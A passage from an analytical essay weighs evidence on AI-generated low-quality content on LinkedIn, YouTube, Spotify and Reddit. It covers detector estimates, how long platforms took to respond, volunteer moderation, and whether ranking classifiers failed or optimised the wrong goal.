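The overall share has stayed at 18% to 19% since July, but GPTZero's sales page *AI Vision* has featured a countdown to an entirely AI-generated internet and a projection that LinkedIn could be nearly 100% AI by 2031. The firm's commercial interest is a reason to trust its forecasts less than its counts.

Press summaries can add errors. 凤凰网 reported that Pangram found AI had generated nearly half of X posts longer than 50 words, but Spero's figure is for X's long-form articles, of which 23.9% were fully AI-generated and another 22.9% partly so.

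LinkedIn's 40% drop in slop views and GPTZero's steady 42% share of AI-written posts can both be right, because LinkedIn counts views of posts it considers worthless, while GPTZero counts AI-written posts of any quality. Srinivasan said many members use AI to refine their thoughts, and a detector may flag their posts too.

The same caution applies to email, where spam filters are among the oldest deployed classifiers. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* cites Columbia University research that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025. That figure doesn't measure how often filters fail, because AI's share of spam could reach 100% without any more spam getting past them.

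### Evidence that ranking systems promoted empty content

A new account is a useful test of a recommendation system because the system has no data yet on what the user likes. Kapwing, which makes AI-driven video-editing software, ran this test on YouTube in 2025. More than 20% of the first short videos YouTube recommended were AI-generated slop, according to 凤凰网. Kapwing also estimated that one of the most popular slop channels earned up to $4.25 million a year. YouTube later suspended the channel from its revenue programme.

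This is the best direct evidence that a ranking system promoted such videos, because the new users hadn't asked for them. But Kapwing decided what counted as slop, and the test has no baseline for how common slop was among the short videos available. If 40% of them were slop, a system that recommended 20% slop would be filtering out much of it, but if only 5% were, the same system would be favouring it. A new account also tends to get what is popular with other users, so the result may reflect their clicks.

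*nobody on linkedin called out my AI slop* reports that a LinkedIn post with AI-generated text and an AI-generated image, published with no further thought, got more likes and views than the average for its author's posts from the previous 12 months. One post proves very little, since views vary widely and the image may have helped.

When a post gets many comments, LinkedIn's algorithm is more likely to treat it as popular and show it to others, according to Entrepreneur. Members then began using AI tools that comment automatically, so comments became weaker evidence that anyone had read the post. LinkedIn says it now blocks hundreds of thousands of automated slop comments a day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The company's own account supports the view that "many comments means popular" is an outdated premise, like "polished means useful". LinkedIn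 hasn't disclosed how many posts gained reach from automated comments before it started blocking them.

The Velvet Sundown, a band on Spotify, is often cited as a failure of recommendation. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) reports that the band appeared in June 2025 and attracted over 850,000 monthly listeners, and that its self-described creator revealed in July that it was wholly AI-generated. The audience figure doesn't show how many listeners found the band through Spotify's recommendations and how many looked it up after reading about it. Some may have liked the songs. Spotify's Duboff said in September 2025 that engagement with mainly prompt-generated tracks was "de minimis", which would make the band an exception, but Spotify gave no number.

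Narayanan's collection covers 50 kinds of communication that AI has made easy to produce, from insurance claims to music demos, and he grades the evidence for each. He rates Cui, Dias and Ye's study of Freelancer.com cover letters most highly as evidence that a useful signal has been lost. That study measured employers' choices, so it is only indirect evidence about deployed classifiers.

### How long the companies took to react

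Companies don't publish the dates needed to calculate their detection gaps, but we can still set an upper limit for LinkedIn's. AI-generated content can't have done harm before it appeared in quantity, and LinkedIn must have known about the problem by the time it announced a response.

Lexiconn's *The AI Slop Epidemic on LinkedIn* cites a study of 8,795 long LinkedIn posts by Originality.ai, another detection company. Almost none of the posts from before 2023 were likely AI-written, but by late 2024 the share was 54%. GPTZero's and Pangram's figures for 2026 are lower, probably more because the detectors and samples differ than because the share fell.

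| Platform | Earliest dated sign | Dated response | Estimate of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | AI posts begin to rise, early 2023 | New detectors, May 2026 | At most about 40 months |
| Spotify (The Velvet Sundown only) | Band appears, June 2025 | Creator's admission, July 2025 | At most two months |
| Deezer | 10,000 AI tracks a day, January 2025 | Detection tool, January 2025 | Unknown, because the rise began before the first count |
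| YouTube | Kapwing's test, 2025 | Chief executive names AI slop a priority for 2026 | Unknown, because the start has no date |

The true gap at LinkedIn may be far shorter than 40 months, because its staff could have known about the problem for years and been slow or unwilling to act.

Platforms can take a long time to respond even after detection. The Velvet Sundown was widely known by July 2025, but Spotify didn't announce an "AI Persona" badge for artists whose public identity appears to be AI-generated until August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Spotify now leaves such profiles out of its recommendations by default. The badge is based on the artist's apparent identity, not on how the music was made, so a real person who uploads AI-generated songs won't get one. For the music itself, Spotify relies on artists to disclose their use of AI, and it acknowledges that a missing credit doesn't mean AI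 wasn't involved.

Other platforms acted at about the same time. Gao and colleagues found that, in spring 2025, nearly a third of 40 platforms had no explicit rules on AI-generated content. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) listed measures that eight large platforms, including Pinterest, TikTok and Snapchat, had taken by August 2026. The companies may have detected similar problems at similar times, or they may all have responded to the same public irritation.

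### Sites that rely on volunteer moderators

Reddit and Wikipedia have much lower shares of AI-generated content than LinkedIn. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, puts both at around 5% and gives much of the credit to volunteer moderators. She studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer history questions.

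Gilbert describes a ranking problem older than ChatGPT. On Reddit, early answers have more time to collect upvotes, and the algorithm then promotes them further. A good historical answer takes hours to write, so a quick joke would usually rank above it. AskHistorians' moderators therefore remove every answer that isn't in-depth, and they treat AI-generated answers in much the same way. They read each answer and ignore its votes, so they can catch fluent, empty answers that the algorithm would promote.

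Gilbert admits that the moderators also make mistakes. Her team has banned real people it took for bots and has wrongly accused others of using AI. Some of those people left the community. Members also accuse one another, and the targets are often people who learned English as a second language or who have disabilities. One target was a famous historian. Gilbert gives no count of correct or mistaken removals, so the moderators' error rate can't be compared with a classifier's.

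Pangram's data suggest that moderation explains less of Reddit's low AI share than Gilbert supposes. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items scanned, and people wrote 98.1% of those replies. Among top-level posts, the AI share was 11.6%, slightly above X's overall 10%, although X relies much less on volunteers to remove posts. LinkedIn also differs from Reddit in ways unrelated to moderation. Its members post under their own names to impress employers and clients, and for years the site offered them AI writing tools.

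Spero also notes that Reddit's limits on posting frequency work against bots that produce hundreds of replies, but not against someone who publishes one AI-written post a day. Those posts reach more people than replies do. A fairer test of what moderators contribute would compare strict and lenient Reddit forums on similar subjects and include removed posts.

### Whether the classifiers failed or the goal was wrong

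A sceptic can accept all of these figures and still deny that any classifier failed. If a company trains a ranking model to predict what people will click, watch or comment on, and people click on AI-generated filler, the model's prediction is correct when it ranks that filler highly. On this view, whoever chose clicks as the goal made the mistake.

For a time, LinkedIn and Meta encouraged AI-generated content rather than overlooking it. Paul Shovlin, an AI expert at Ohio University, told the New York Times that many platforms gained engagement from slop before it became a burden. LinkedIn began adding AI features in 2023, according to Stuff, and dropped its tool for rewriting posts only in July 2026. That same week, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's new image and video generators would greatly expand what people can discover on its platforms.

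LinkedIn has also complained about "attention-bait" videos, such as a long clip of construction accidents paired with generic safety advice. According to Entrepreneur, many such videos had done well on Instagram and other platforms before people reposted them on LinkedIn. A model that predicted they would hold viewers' attention was correct. It is also hard to count missed generic posts as a failure of LinkedIn's older ranking models if nobody had trained them to detect such posts.

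But this reading can't explain engagement that didn't come from people. A ranking model that uses comments as a sign of interest makes a mistake when software writes the comments. A music service makes a similar mistake if it recommends a track because bots have played it. In both cases, the model would need repair even if its goal stayed the same. Both readings are probably true of some content, but published figures don't show how much falls under each.

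Companies could settle this with data they probably already have. They could start by disclosing how well the ranking model's predictions match the behaviour of real people over time. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of viewers will comment on a group of posts. If 5% still comment after the company excludes automated accounts, the model is accurate and the problem is the goal. If only 2% do, the model is out of date.

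That comparison would not test a classifier built to judge quality. To test one, a company could draw random samples of posts it promoted in 2022 and in 2026, mix them, and have reviewers label them all under the same guidelines without seeing the dates. It would then publish the labels beside the scores the posts received at the time. If posts scored 0.8 were substantial 80% of the time in 2022 and 50% in 2026, the classifier failed. If the scores were just as accurate in 2026 but the feed got worse, the company gave them too little weight.

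Two further disclosures would help with individual cases. The share of an item's views or streams that came from recommendations, rather than from searches and followers, would show how far Spotify's system was responsible for The Velvet Sundown's audience. The date when a company's internal measurements first revealed a problem would let outsiders tell how much of LinkedIn's 40 months passed before the company noticed and how much passed because it decided to wait.
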